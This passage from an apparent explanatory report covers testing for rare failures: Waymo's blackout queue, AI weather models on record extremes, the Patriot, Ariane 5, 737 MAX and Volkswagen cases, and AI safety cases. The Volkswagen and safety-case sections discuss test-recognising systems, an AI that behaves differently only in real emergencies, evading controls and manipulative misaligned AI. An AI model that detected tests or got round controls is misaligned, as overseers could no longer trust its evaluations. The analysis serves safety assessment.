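| Involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The cyclist figure is based on three crashes, so it is very uncertain. The injury figure makes the robotaxis look a little safer than they are, because about half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside who could be injured.

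We can't learn much about deaths from either study. Waymo had no fatal crashes in Teoh and colleagues' data, but at the human rate we would expect only about 1.1 over that distance, with a one in three chance of none. With 95% confidence, we can rule out only a fatal crash rate more than about 2.7 times the human rate.

In later figures, through June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. That is about three serious or fatal crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo adjusts for unreported human crashes differently from Teoh and colleagues, but both find almost the same reduction in injuries. However, both rely on the same data, from the companies' crash reports and Waymo's own mileage figures.

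This is strong evidence that the cars have prevented many injuries. Both studies end before the blackout. Waymo's running count covers the blackout but barely reflects it, because stalling in a junction doesn't count as a crash.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

When the power failed, traffic lights went dark along San Francisco's main roads. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns. By Waymo's count, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day.

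At some of the lights, a car sent a request for remote staff to confirm its decision before it moved. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it first began operating. They had worked in smaller outages, but this time so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed, which made the jams worse.

Police officers had to direct traffic by hand, and the city asked people to stay home. Waymo then paused its service in the area, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

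Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of traffic lights that lost power. This is plausible, but Waymo has an interest in that explanation. It published the number of unlit traffic lights its cars crossed, but not how many cars stalled or for how long. If one crossing in 100 had ended in a long wait, the cars would have had a 99% success rate, but about 70 crossings would still have left a car stuck at a junction during an emergency.

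### How a queue forms all at once

Waymo's procedure had worked in small outages, but such a procedure can fail suddenly in a large one if requests arrive faster than remote staff can answer them. Suppose, for illustration, that staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive. The queue grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting, and a car that joins then will wait 600/40 = 15 minutes.

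Now take a smaller outage, with a requests a minute, where a is below 40. If requests arrive at random and take varying times to answer, a standard result in queueing theory puts the average wait for a member of staff at no more than

1/(40 − a) minutes

| Requests per minute | Wait |
|---|---|
| 10 | at most 2 seconds on average |
| 20 | at most 3 seconds on average |
| 30 | at most 6 seconds on average |
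| 60 | 15 minutes after half an hour, and still growing |

In three small outages, with 10, 20 and 30 requests a minute, a company's staff would have answered within seconds each time. Extending that trend to 60 requests a minute would suggest a wait of perhaps 15 seconds. The actual wait is 15 minutes, because the trend breaks at 40 and all three earlier outages were below that.

The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests fall back to 20 a minute after the first half hour, the staff need another 30 minutes to clear the 600 cars. (The example is slightly too gloomy, since a car that is waiting sends no new requests, and a real queue would level off once enough of the fleet was stuck.)

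Tests of one car at a time would have missed this limit, but it could have been calculated without a real blackout from the number of cars on the road, how often a car requests help at a dark traffic light, and how fast staff can answer. A fleet twice the size sends twice as many requests in the same outage, so a procedure can stop working just because the company has grown. Waymo more or less concedes this when it says its changes match the checks to its current scale.

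Waymo's main remedy is to tell the cars about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In the example, halving the number of requests from 60 to 30 a minute would eliminate the queue. The cars lose some of the human checks that Waymo had thought prudent, although they have a fair amount of experience from 7,000 crossings. The remedy is also specific to power cuts. An earthquake that littered the streets with rubble might produce just as many requests for a different reason, and then only more staff, or some general way for cars to get out of the road while they wait, would help.

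### Fire engines and ambulances

On 8 July 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to developers of driverless cars. Over several months, it had found what its head, Jonathan Morrison, called a clear pattern of interference with police and other emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

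Morrison wrote that "emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" He considered the cars' inability to handle them a shortcoming in their capabilities, not a minor software anomaly.

A fleet can meet emergency scenes often, even though one car may seldom meet one. Suppose a robotaxi comes across one every 50,000 miles, which is again an invented figure. At that rate, a private motorist who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet one every five years, while Waymo's 271 million miles would have included about 5,400. If the cars had mishandled 2% of those without a collision, over 100 incidents would be missing from the crash statistics.

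The letter doesn't give enough information to calculate how often driverless cars cause trouble at emergency scenes. It names no company and doesn't include the number of incidents, the number of scenes the cars passed without trouble, or how often human drivers get in the way. A hundred incidents in 5,000 scenes would call for a very different response from a hundred in 500.

Crash rates are also unavailable for every company except Waymo. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless crashes by Cruise, a rival that stopped its driverless service in October 2023, but could not tell whether that was many or few. Companies with good figures have more reason to publish them, so Waymo's record is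 a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

If emergency scenes are as common as Morrison says, regulators should be able to get the missing numbers. Emergency services log the time and place of their calls, and robotaxis record where they are. By matching these records, a regulator could list the scenes each company's cars had encountered and check how the cars behaved at a random sample of them. If a company's cars got through 300 independent scenes without a failure, the formula for failure-free tests would support a failure rate below 1%, at 95% confidence. This would certify the cars for real emergencies using evidence from real emergencies, which is rarely possible, but it wouldn't cover a disaster in which much of the city needs ambulances at once.

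By December 2025, Waymo had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars, and after the blackout it promised to revise the training. Because the letter names nobody, it's hard to tell whether the training worked.

NHTSA asked to meet the developers before the end of July to hear their solutions. It has also begun work on performance standards for driverless cars and on what it describes as its first major guidance for their developers since 2017, according to *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter. The law requires the standards to be objective, which favours a fixed test with the same cones, fire engine and flare for every car. Developers would then know the test in advance, as the 747 pilots knew their usual drills, so an assessor would learn more by rearranging the scene for each car.

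### Weather that broke the record

Robotaxi results are harder to interpret because they also depend on remote staff and company procedures. AI weather models have neither, and there is no reason to suspect that they perform better because they are being tested. If they do worse in extreme weather than in ordinary weather, the weather itself must be the reason.

Traditional forecasting models use the laws of motion and heat to calculate how the air will move. An AI model instead learns from decades of past weather how conditions usually develop. It needs far less computing power to run, and on average it is often more accurate. Record-breaking weather is a hard test for it because, by definition, the local record contains nothing as extreme. The 2021 heatwave in the north-western United States and Canada broke some local temperature records by as much as 5°C (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models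 still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*).

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, took the highest and lowest values for each place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the years on which most of the AI models had trained. They then looked for later weather outside these ranges. In 2020 alone they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. The number of separate events is much smaller, because one heatwave can break the record at hundreds of neighbouring grid points. Many of the records were also not emergencies, since an unusually mild January night counts as a heat record.

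Over all the weather of 2020, the AI models GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better at most ranges than HRES, the leading physics-based model, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs. Those two and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, also predicted wind better than HRES. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at nearly every range, and its lead was greatest for forecasts only a few days ahead.

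The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if a soft ceiling near the old record limited their forecasts. If the old record is 40°C and a model never forecasts much above it, the forecast will be about one degree too low on a day that reaches 41°C and about five degrees too low on a day that reaches 45°C. The errors are therefore largest when people most need the warning. The AI models also tended to fail on the same events, so a weather service would gain less than it hoped from running three of them.

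There are exceptions. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, perhaps because it had learned from similar storms in other regions.

### Misses and false alarms

Grading forecasts only on days when a record fell would give an excellent mark to a forecaster who predicted record heat every day, because they would never miss a record. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues knew about it and ran other checks, including one on cases where HRES and GraphCast had both predicted a record, and HRES still did better.

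Zhang then joined a second team that put the question differently. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, used forecasts for 2022, made between one and ten days ahead, and counted both kinds of mistake. In each cell, the first figure is the share of real records that the model missed, and the second is the share of its predicted records that never happened:

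| Model | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% / 65% | 49% / 46% | 62% / 62% |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% / 50% | 70% / 37% | 91% / 68% |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% / 29% | 65% / 22% | 90% / 36% |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% / 50% | 94% / 43% | 96% / 76% |

HRES misses fewer records of every kind, but it predicts about 50% more heat records than occur. For every 1,000 heat records that occur, HRES correctly predicts 531 and raises 990 false alarms, while Aurora correctly predicts 268 and raises 112 false alarms.

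Whether Aurora or HRES is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Switching from Aurora to HRES avoids 263 misses but adds 878 false alarms, so HRES is the better choice if a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. A city that has to open cooling centres for frail people would probably put the ratio well above that, but a power company that pays for extra capacity after every warning might not.

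Each scoring method contains an unstated choice about how to weigh misses against false alarms. HRES generally wins under the method that scores only days when a record fell. Aurora generally wins under another, which penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, and there HRES does much worse at longer ranges. Biegert and colleagues point out that the second method may not suit people for whom a miss is the worse mistake, as it surely is in most emergencies.

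They also found that all four models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about coming extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less. The models differed mainly in how readily they forecast extreme values from that information. A forecaster could correct some of this by, for example, issuing a heat warning whenever Aurora predicted a temperature within a degree or two of the record. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), some of the same researchers recalibrated every model's forecasts before scoring them. AI models, particularly GraphCast and Fuxi, then gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds.

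### Forecasts that give a range

A Swedish researcher told Tandon that the AI models in these comparisons are an older generation. Each gives a single forecast and is trained to be close on average. Suppose there is a two in three chance of 36°C tomorrow and a one in three chance of 42°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 38°C, a temperature that won't occur. If the record is 40°C, the model would not predict a new one. HRES calculates one possible future, so it would predict 42°C about a third of the time.

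Averaging of this kind could explain much of the apparent ceiling, even if the models can predict new extremes. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found the widest gap a day or two ahead, when the future is least uncertain and averaging should matter least.

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of several dozen possible forecasts, as weather services have long done with physics-based models. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on the heat records of 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every one of the physics-based ensemble's 50 forecasts. For the AI ensembles, the figure was between 9% and 21%. On record-breaking days, the average of the AI forecasts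 was off by 1.4 to 2.9°C, and the average of the physics-based forecasts by 2.8 to 4.1°C.

Twelve hours before the heat peaked in London on 19 July 2022, all the physics-based forecasts were too low, while the AI ensembles still gave a substantial probability to the temperature the city reached.

So the newer AI models have reversed the earlier result, at least for heat. After a routine statistical correction, only 9% to 16% of the records lay above all of the physics-based ensemble's forecasts, about as few as for the AI models, but the AI models still did better on scores that also count false alarms.

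The size of the AI models' lead depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Researchers usually use a reconstruction of the weather on a grid, but two standard reconstructions disagreed widely about the records broken in 2022. One contained 622,799 record-breaking cases and the other 795,818, with only 317,268 in common. Against the first, the AI models lost much of their advantage and sometimes fell behind. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used readings from 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles again did better, but 50% to 52% of the station records were still above all their forecasts, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

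Weather forecasting is close to an ideal case for this kind of testing. Extreme weather happens somewhere every week, anyone can grade an old forecast without endangering people, and forecasts don't change the weather. Even so, the models' ranking changed with the scoring method, the reference data and the model generation. Wessel and colleagues covered one year and one variable, and left open whether AI models can predict unprecedented cyclones or downpours. Zhang and colleagues advised weather services to keep running both kinds of model side by side. That still looks sensible for storms, where the single-forecast AI models missed about nine in ten wind records.

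## Accidents in systems that had passed their tests

Unlike weather models, many systems face real extremes so rarely that engineers don't learn what their tests left out until an accident is investigated. Official reports on four cases give enough detail to compare the tests with the real event. In three, a Patriot missile battery, a European rocket and a Boeing airliner met conditions that their tests had not included. In the fourth, Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that detected when they were being tested.

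### A clock that drifted

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A battery of Patriot missiles protected the nearby air base, but it never fired at the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, explains how an error in the battery's timekeeping kept it from firing.

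The Patriot had done well in tests. Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, reports that the Army said all engineering tests of this version against missile targets had succeeded. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, a US Army history, describes two tests of an earlier version, which intercepted a short-range Lance missile in 1986 and, in 1987, another Patriot set up to fly like an enemy missile.

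The Patriot's designers had expected a battery to run for only a few hours in one place and then move so that Soviet forces couldn't find it. The battery at Dhahran had stayed in place and run for more than 100 hours.

After a Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer calculates where the Scud should appear next and ignores everything outside that area, which engineers call the range gate. The calculation depends on the time. The clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. As *The Patriot Missile Failure* explains, 0.1 has endless digits in binary, much as one third does in decimal, and the computer cut it off after 24. The stored value was too small by about 0.0000000954. A hundred hours contain 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the clock was wrong by

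3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO lists how the error grew:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the shift was large enough for the radar to lose a Scud. In a test during the first hour, the shift would have been seven metres at most. Even thousands of successful interceptions with freshly started batteries would not have revealed the problem.

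Skeel (1992) argues in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the clock error should not have mattered. The computer needed the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are wrong by almost the same amount, subtracting one from the other nearly removes the error. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about two millimetres. But programmers had added a more accurate time conversion in only some of the places where the program needed it. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the error no longer cancelled out and proved fatal.

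The Army had a warning on 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so after 20 hours it would reach 50%, when the system loses its target. Officials didn't do this calculation because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. They did correct the software, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the battery would have reset the clock in about 90 seconds.

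The corrected software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, according to Army documents cited in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991). GAO found that it reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

Engineers could easily have run the missing test by leaving a Patriot battery on for a week and having it track a simulated Scud every few hours, without firing anything. The Army did run an endurance test after the war. A correct clock might not have saved the soldiers, though, because Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

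### Software from an older rocket

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket swerved off course about 37 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes the accident in detail.

Ariane 5 carried two identical units that measured its position and movements, one active and one as a backup. Their design and software came almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4. Part of the software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart a briefly interrupted countdown without spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

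The alignment software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and had to store it in 16 bits, which can hold numbers only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large. The backup unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. About a twentieth of a second later, the active unit did the same and sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles hard to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

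This was a common-cause failure. Both units ran the same software and received much the same measurements, so the backup did not protect against a design error.

Engineers had tested the two inertial reference units in environments harsher than they expected on Ariane 5. They had also simulated many complete flights, some with equipment failures, but used a simple software model in place of the units. Nobody had tested a real unit with simulated Ariane 5 flight data. The companies involved had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 flight path out of the unit's specification, so a unit could meet every written requirement and still be unable to fly on this rocket.

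According to the board, engineers would have exposed the fault if they had put a unit on a turntable, turned it as the rocket would turn, and sent it simulated acceleration signals for the predicted flight. The cause of the accident is about as certain as such a finding can be. Investigators ran the unit's software with the real flight data, and it failed in the same way. They also read the error from the memory of both units, which they recovered from the wreckage.

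Ariane 4's successful flights were good evidence about Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 had a different operational profile. A thousand more Ariane 4 flights would not have exposed the fault, because the number that overflowed on Ariane 5 could never get too large on Ariane 4's flight path.

### Alarms that the simulator left out

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 on board. Both aircraft had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On both flights, the left sensor showed a far steeper angle than the right one, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down when it shouldn't have.

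Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the American accident investigators, Boeing had pilots experience this in a simulator. The simulator moved the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controls, just as a mistaken activation would. The pilots could see a wheel in the cockpit turning, feel the control column getting heavier and notice the nose dropping.

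Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem readily, act at once, need no exceptional skill or strength, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It made the same assumptions for all its models, in line with guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA. It therefore rated the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

Boeing moved the stabiliser directly in the simulator, so the simulated aircraft had no faulty sensor. In the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off the captain's stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The pilots had to work out which of several problems to deal with first while the nose kept going down.

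The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 of these movements in six minutes but could not keep up with the last few. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches that cut off the stabiliser's motor, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the aircraft was still badly out of balance, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The data also suggest they later turned the motor back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

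A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself, switched off its motor and landed safely. So a test with a realistic sensor failure might not have exposed the danger at the first attempt. If two crews in three would have coped, three test crews would all have coped 30% of the time, and ten would all have coped about 2% of the time. Boeing would have needed to simulate the sensor failure itself, reproduce every alert, and test many crews who didn't know what was coming. The simulator study of 747 pilots shows how much it matters that crews don't know.

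This evidence is weaker than the Ariane evidence. The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports, and its chairman stressed that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The report does establish that Boeing's test left out the alerts and that all three crews responded differently from what Boeing had assumed.

### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's case involved neither an emergency nor an accident. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* describes the cheating as a threat to public health but not a safety hazard. In the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen admitted that its employees had designed the software to cheat.

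In about 2006, Volkswagen managers realised that they couldn't build a diesel engine that met new American limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, and still attracted enough buyers. In the official test, whose procedure was public, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while its driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised this sequence, kept the emission controls working properly during the test and cut them back in ordinary driving. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the regulator's list of the cues the software used, which included the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.

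Some engineers objected in 2006, but a manager told them to go ahead and not to get caught. American regulators certified the cars year after year, starting with the 2009 models, and about 585,000 cars with such software were sold in the United States by 2015.

In 2012, parts began to fail in some Volkswagen cars, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving these cars in test mode on the road, which put too much strain on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also made the software rely more on steering-wheel movement to detect a test, because the wheel isn't turned when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen told customers that the update would improve their cars. The update made cars that were already certified and on the road better at detecting the test.

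The first public evidence came from Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. The West Virginia University team fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and measured their emissions on five routes in California. Two of the cars had stayed well below the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the official laboratory test, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens. The third car met the limit except on a hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

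Cold starts, which usually raise emissions, could not explain the difference, because the laboratory test included one and the road tests began with warm engines. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, one of the Volkswagens averaged six times the limit. It stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady motorway speed, so researchers who had measured it only there would not have found the excess emissions.

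Even then, the measurements didn't reveal the cause. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they had tested. For more than a year, regulators asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions, and the company gave false explanations, such as differences in driving. On 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told the regulators that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the rollers.

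### Missing conditions and recognised tests

Repeating the original tests would not have exposed any of the four problems, but the remedies differ. The Patriot's clock, Ariane's alignment software and MCAS would have behaved in a laboratory as they did in the real event if somebody had reproduced the right conditions. Once engineers know the missing condition, they can add it to the tests for every later version.

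| Case | What the tests lacked | A test that could have exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Days of continuous running | Tracking simulated Scuds for a week |
| Ariane 5 | The new rocket's flight path | Feeding that path into a real unit |
| 737 MAX | The alerts from a failed sensor | Failing the sensor with unprepared crews |
| Volkswagen | Any departure from the published sequence | Measuring emissions on ordinary roads |

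Volkswagen's cars had software that recognised the official test, so a more exact copy of that test would only have been easier to recognise. Regulators had to make their tests less predictable. After the scandal, the US environmental regulator told carmakers that it would add checks designed to find such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. If the regulator had published a second fixed sequence instead, a dishonest company could have programmed its cars to recognise that one too.

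The road measurements worked because the cars were in real use on ordinary roads, so the software did not treat the drive as a test. Ordinary driving is also common, and measuring it harms nobody. Testers have no such convenient way to measure behaviour in real emergencies, so an AI system that behaved differently only in those emergencies would look the same as a safe system in every test they could run.

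The Volkswagen case shows that a system that detects when it is being tested can stay certified for years, even if it relies on a few simple cues. But engineers designed the software to do this, so the case isn't evidence that AI training produces such systems by accident.

### What accident reports leave out

Unlike a failure rate, an accident report can show step by step how a system failed. One well-documented accident is enough to refute the claim that a system must be safe because it passed its tests. It also gives engineers a specific fault to look for in other systems, such as software that keeps running when it is no longer needed.

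But the missing test looks more obvious in a report than it did beforehand. Ariane's engineers had found seven variables whose conversion might fail in this way. They protected only four, partly to limit the load on the computer. They reasoned that the other three, including the one whose failed conversion destroyed the rocket, either could not physically grow too large or had a wide safety margin. The board considered the reasons for leaving the real units out of the flight simulations technically valid, though it disagreed with the decision. It also pointed out that reviews on such a project catch thousands of other problems.

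Engineers can't test everything that might look obvious later. They can test 50 unusual conditions one at a time, but those conditions form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. A missing test should therefore be judged against the other tests under consideration at the time. By that standard, the Army's mistake with the Patriot is harder to excuse than the one made with Ariane, because the Army had measurements of the fault two weeks before the attack and needed only a short calculation to see the danger.

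Accident reports also come from a very selective sample, because investigators seldom write about successes such as a rocket that reused old software and reached orbit. If the faulty Lion Air aircraft had been properly repaired after its previous flight, few people would have heard about that flight. The four reports would read the same whether the failures occurred among ten tested systems or ten thousand.

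The Patriot's clock error at Dhahran is known to a fraction of a second, but there is no reliable failure rate for the system in that war, even though Iraq fired about 81 Scuds. The Army claimed that Patriots had successfully engaged more than 80% of the Scuds within their range in Saudi Arabia and more than 50% in Israel. Hildreth found printed tracking data for only about a fifth of the cases in which the Army claimed to have destroyed a warhead. In only one case did the data show that the Patriot's fuse had gone off at its target. American commanders had decided not to use portable data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

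Systems that recognise tests are probably even harder to count, because the better a system is at recognising tests, the less likely anyone is to investigate it. The road measurements that exposed Volkswagen came from a project with a budget of about $69,000, and the university's research centre, CAFEE (2019), says chance played a major role. Nobody knows how many similar programs went unnoticed because no one measured the cars' emissions on the road.

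## What a safety case can add to test results

Boeing's simulator results and the test results for Ariane's sensor units were correct. The mistakes were in the assumptions that connected those results to real flights, such as Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the problem. In a safety case, engineers write such assumptions down so that other people can challenge them before an accident.

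A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. AI researchers borrowed the idea from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of how they use it, quotes a definition that goes back to Britain's Ministry of Defence in 2007.

### A short case for a chemical plant

Suppose a company wants an AI system to watch a chemical plant and shut it down in an emergency by closing the valves that feed the reactor. A very short safety case might look like this:

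- Claim: the shutdown will fail in fewer than one emergency in 100.
- Context: this plant, this version of the software, and the emergencies that the plant's engineers have listed, such as fires and cooling failures.
- Evidence about the computer: it gave the right order in 4,603 simulated emergencies out of 4,603, which supports a failure rate below one in 1,000 at 99% confidence.
- Evidence about the valves: valves of this type have closed properly about 920 times in a row, which supports a failure rate below one in 200 at 99% confidence.
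- Argument: a shutdown fails only if the computer doesn't give the order or the valves don't close. The two limits add up to 0.6%, which is below 1%.

Each limit carries a 1% risk of error, so both hold with at least 98% confidence. The arithmetic is right, but the argument leaves out an assumption the company needs to reach its claim, that the computer and the valves work about as well in a real emergency as they did in the tests. None of the evidence supports this assumption, because the computer's emergencies were simulated and the valves closed on ordinary days.

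If an assessor is 90% sure of the missing step, confidence in the whole claim could be as low as 88%. Running a million more simulations and testing every valve daily would add at most two percentage points.

A defeater is a reason which, if true, would break a step in the case. The missing step has several:

| Defeater | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Fire damages the sensors, which sent perfect readings in every simulation | Simulations with missing and false readings |
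| A power cut stops the computer and the cooling pumps together | Valves that close by themselves when they lose power |
| Dozens of alarms sound at once, but the simulations had one or two | Simulations that combine several faults |
| The system recognises simulated readings and acts differently on real ones | A separate shutdown device that doesn't rely on the AI |

Engineers can answer a defeater with evidence, as they would for the damaged sensors, or change the plant, as with the valves. They can also narrow the claim. For example, excluding fires that reach the control room makes the claim easier to support and shows the owner where the plant has no proven protection. An unresolved defeater should stay in the document and lower the stated confidence.

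### Four ways round the gap

Companies can also try to make a safety case that depends less on how the system will behave in an emergency. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes arguments that an AI system is unable to cause the harm, that outside measures control it, or that it is trustworthy. Christiano's work on low-stakes settings suggests limiting how much any one decision matters.

| Argument | Evidence it needs | When it expires |
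|---|---|---|
| The system lacks the ability to do the harm | Tests in which skilled people try to get the most out of it | When a new model, tool or technique supplies the ability |
| Outside limits contain it | Attacks on the limits by people at least as capable as the system | When the system can do better than the attackers |
| Its internals show what it is aiming at | Readings that somebody has checked against known answers | When developers retrain it, or conditions differ from those checked |
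| No single decision can do much harm | An estimate of the worst possible decision and of how fast people can correct it | When the system gets more power, more copies or less supervision |

An inability argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on what the system is inclined to do. If the only command the plant's computer can send is "close", it can't flood the reactor by opening a valve. Such an argument can rule out harmful actions, but it can't rule out a failure to act, which the owner fears most, because any system is able to do nothing.

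An inability argument also works only for a limited time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability, for which methods are relatively well established, and that later ones will need other arguments once systems cross dangerous thresholds. At the time, nobody had established methods for those other arguments. Developers will then have to depend on their least tested arguments just as the systems become more dangerous.

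To contain a failure, the plant's owner could add a mechanical pressure switch that closes the valves at a fixed pressure, whatever the computer does. Suppose the switch fails in one emergency in 100 and the computer in one in 50. If these failures are independent, both fail in only one emergency in 5,000. Both devices use the same valves, so the plant's safety now depends mainly on whether the valves work.

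A system that might try to get around its limits is harder to contain. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a paper on AI systems that might manipulate the people around them, explains why. The developer has a red team attack the controls, and then has to argue that the system couldn't find a better attack than the red team did. That argument becomes hard to justify once the system is about as good as human experts. The developer would then need evidence that the system reliably behaves as intended even though it could do harm.

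Some of this evidence might come from probes that read a model's internal activity. If the plant's owner relied on a probe, it would have the same gap in evidence as the computer, because nobody has checked the probe in a real emergency either. For now, probe readings can support the other arguments but can't replace them.

*Safety Cases* also describes deference, in which a developer relies on credible AI advisers who judge the system safe. This may become useful if people can no longer follow the technical details, but somebody first has to show that the advisers are honest and competent.

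The owner could lower the stakes by keeping 50 kilograms of the dangerous chemical on site instead of five tonnes. A failed shutdown might then require evacuating a building instead of a town. The owner would have to reduce the stock before an emergency, and the argument stops applying as soon as the company goes back to larger batches. For this plant, the smaller stock and the pressure switch are the most convincing additions, because neither requires anyone to predict how an AI system will behave under conditions it has never encountered.

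### When two lines of evidence share an assumption

A safety case with several lines of evidence is often stronger than a case with one. Suppose a set of simulated emergencies and a study of the system's internals would each miss a dangerous system 5% of the time. If they miss for unrelated reasons, both will miss it only once in 400 times.

Suppose instead that both used the same simulator, and that there is a 4% chance that its readings are too unrealistic to provoke the dangerous behaviour. Each line of evidence still misses 5% of the time, but most of those misses now happen together, so the chance that both miss rises from 0.25% to about 4%. A third study with the same simulator would hardly reduce that chance. The company would gain more from one check with a different weakness, such as a review of how the plant's controls performed in past fires.

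*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows how doubt about one assumption can put a ceiling on confidence. The assessor gives a chance θ to the software having no faults at all, and a chance φ to the tests being so alike that they all give the same result. However many clean tests the software passes, the most cautious estimate of the assessor's confidence that it meets a limit b can't rise above

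θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ)

If θ is 50%, φ is 5% and b is one in 10,000, the ceiling is about 91%. To go higher, the assessor has to find out whether the tests really differ.

### Increasing exposure in steps

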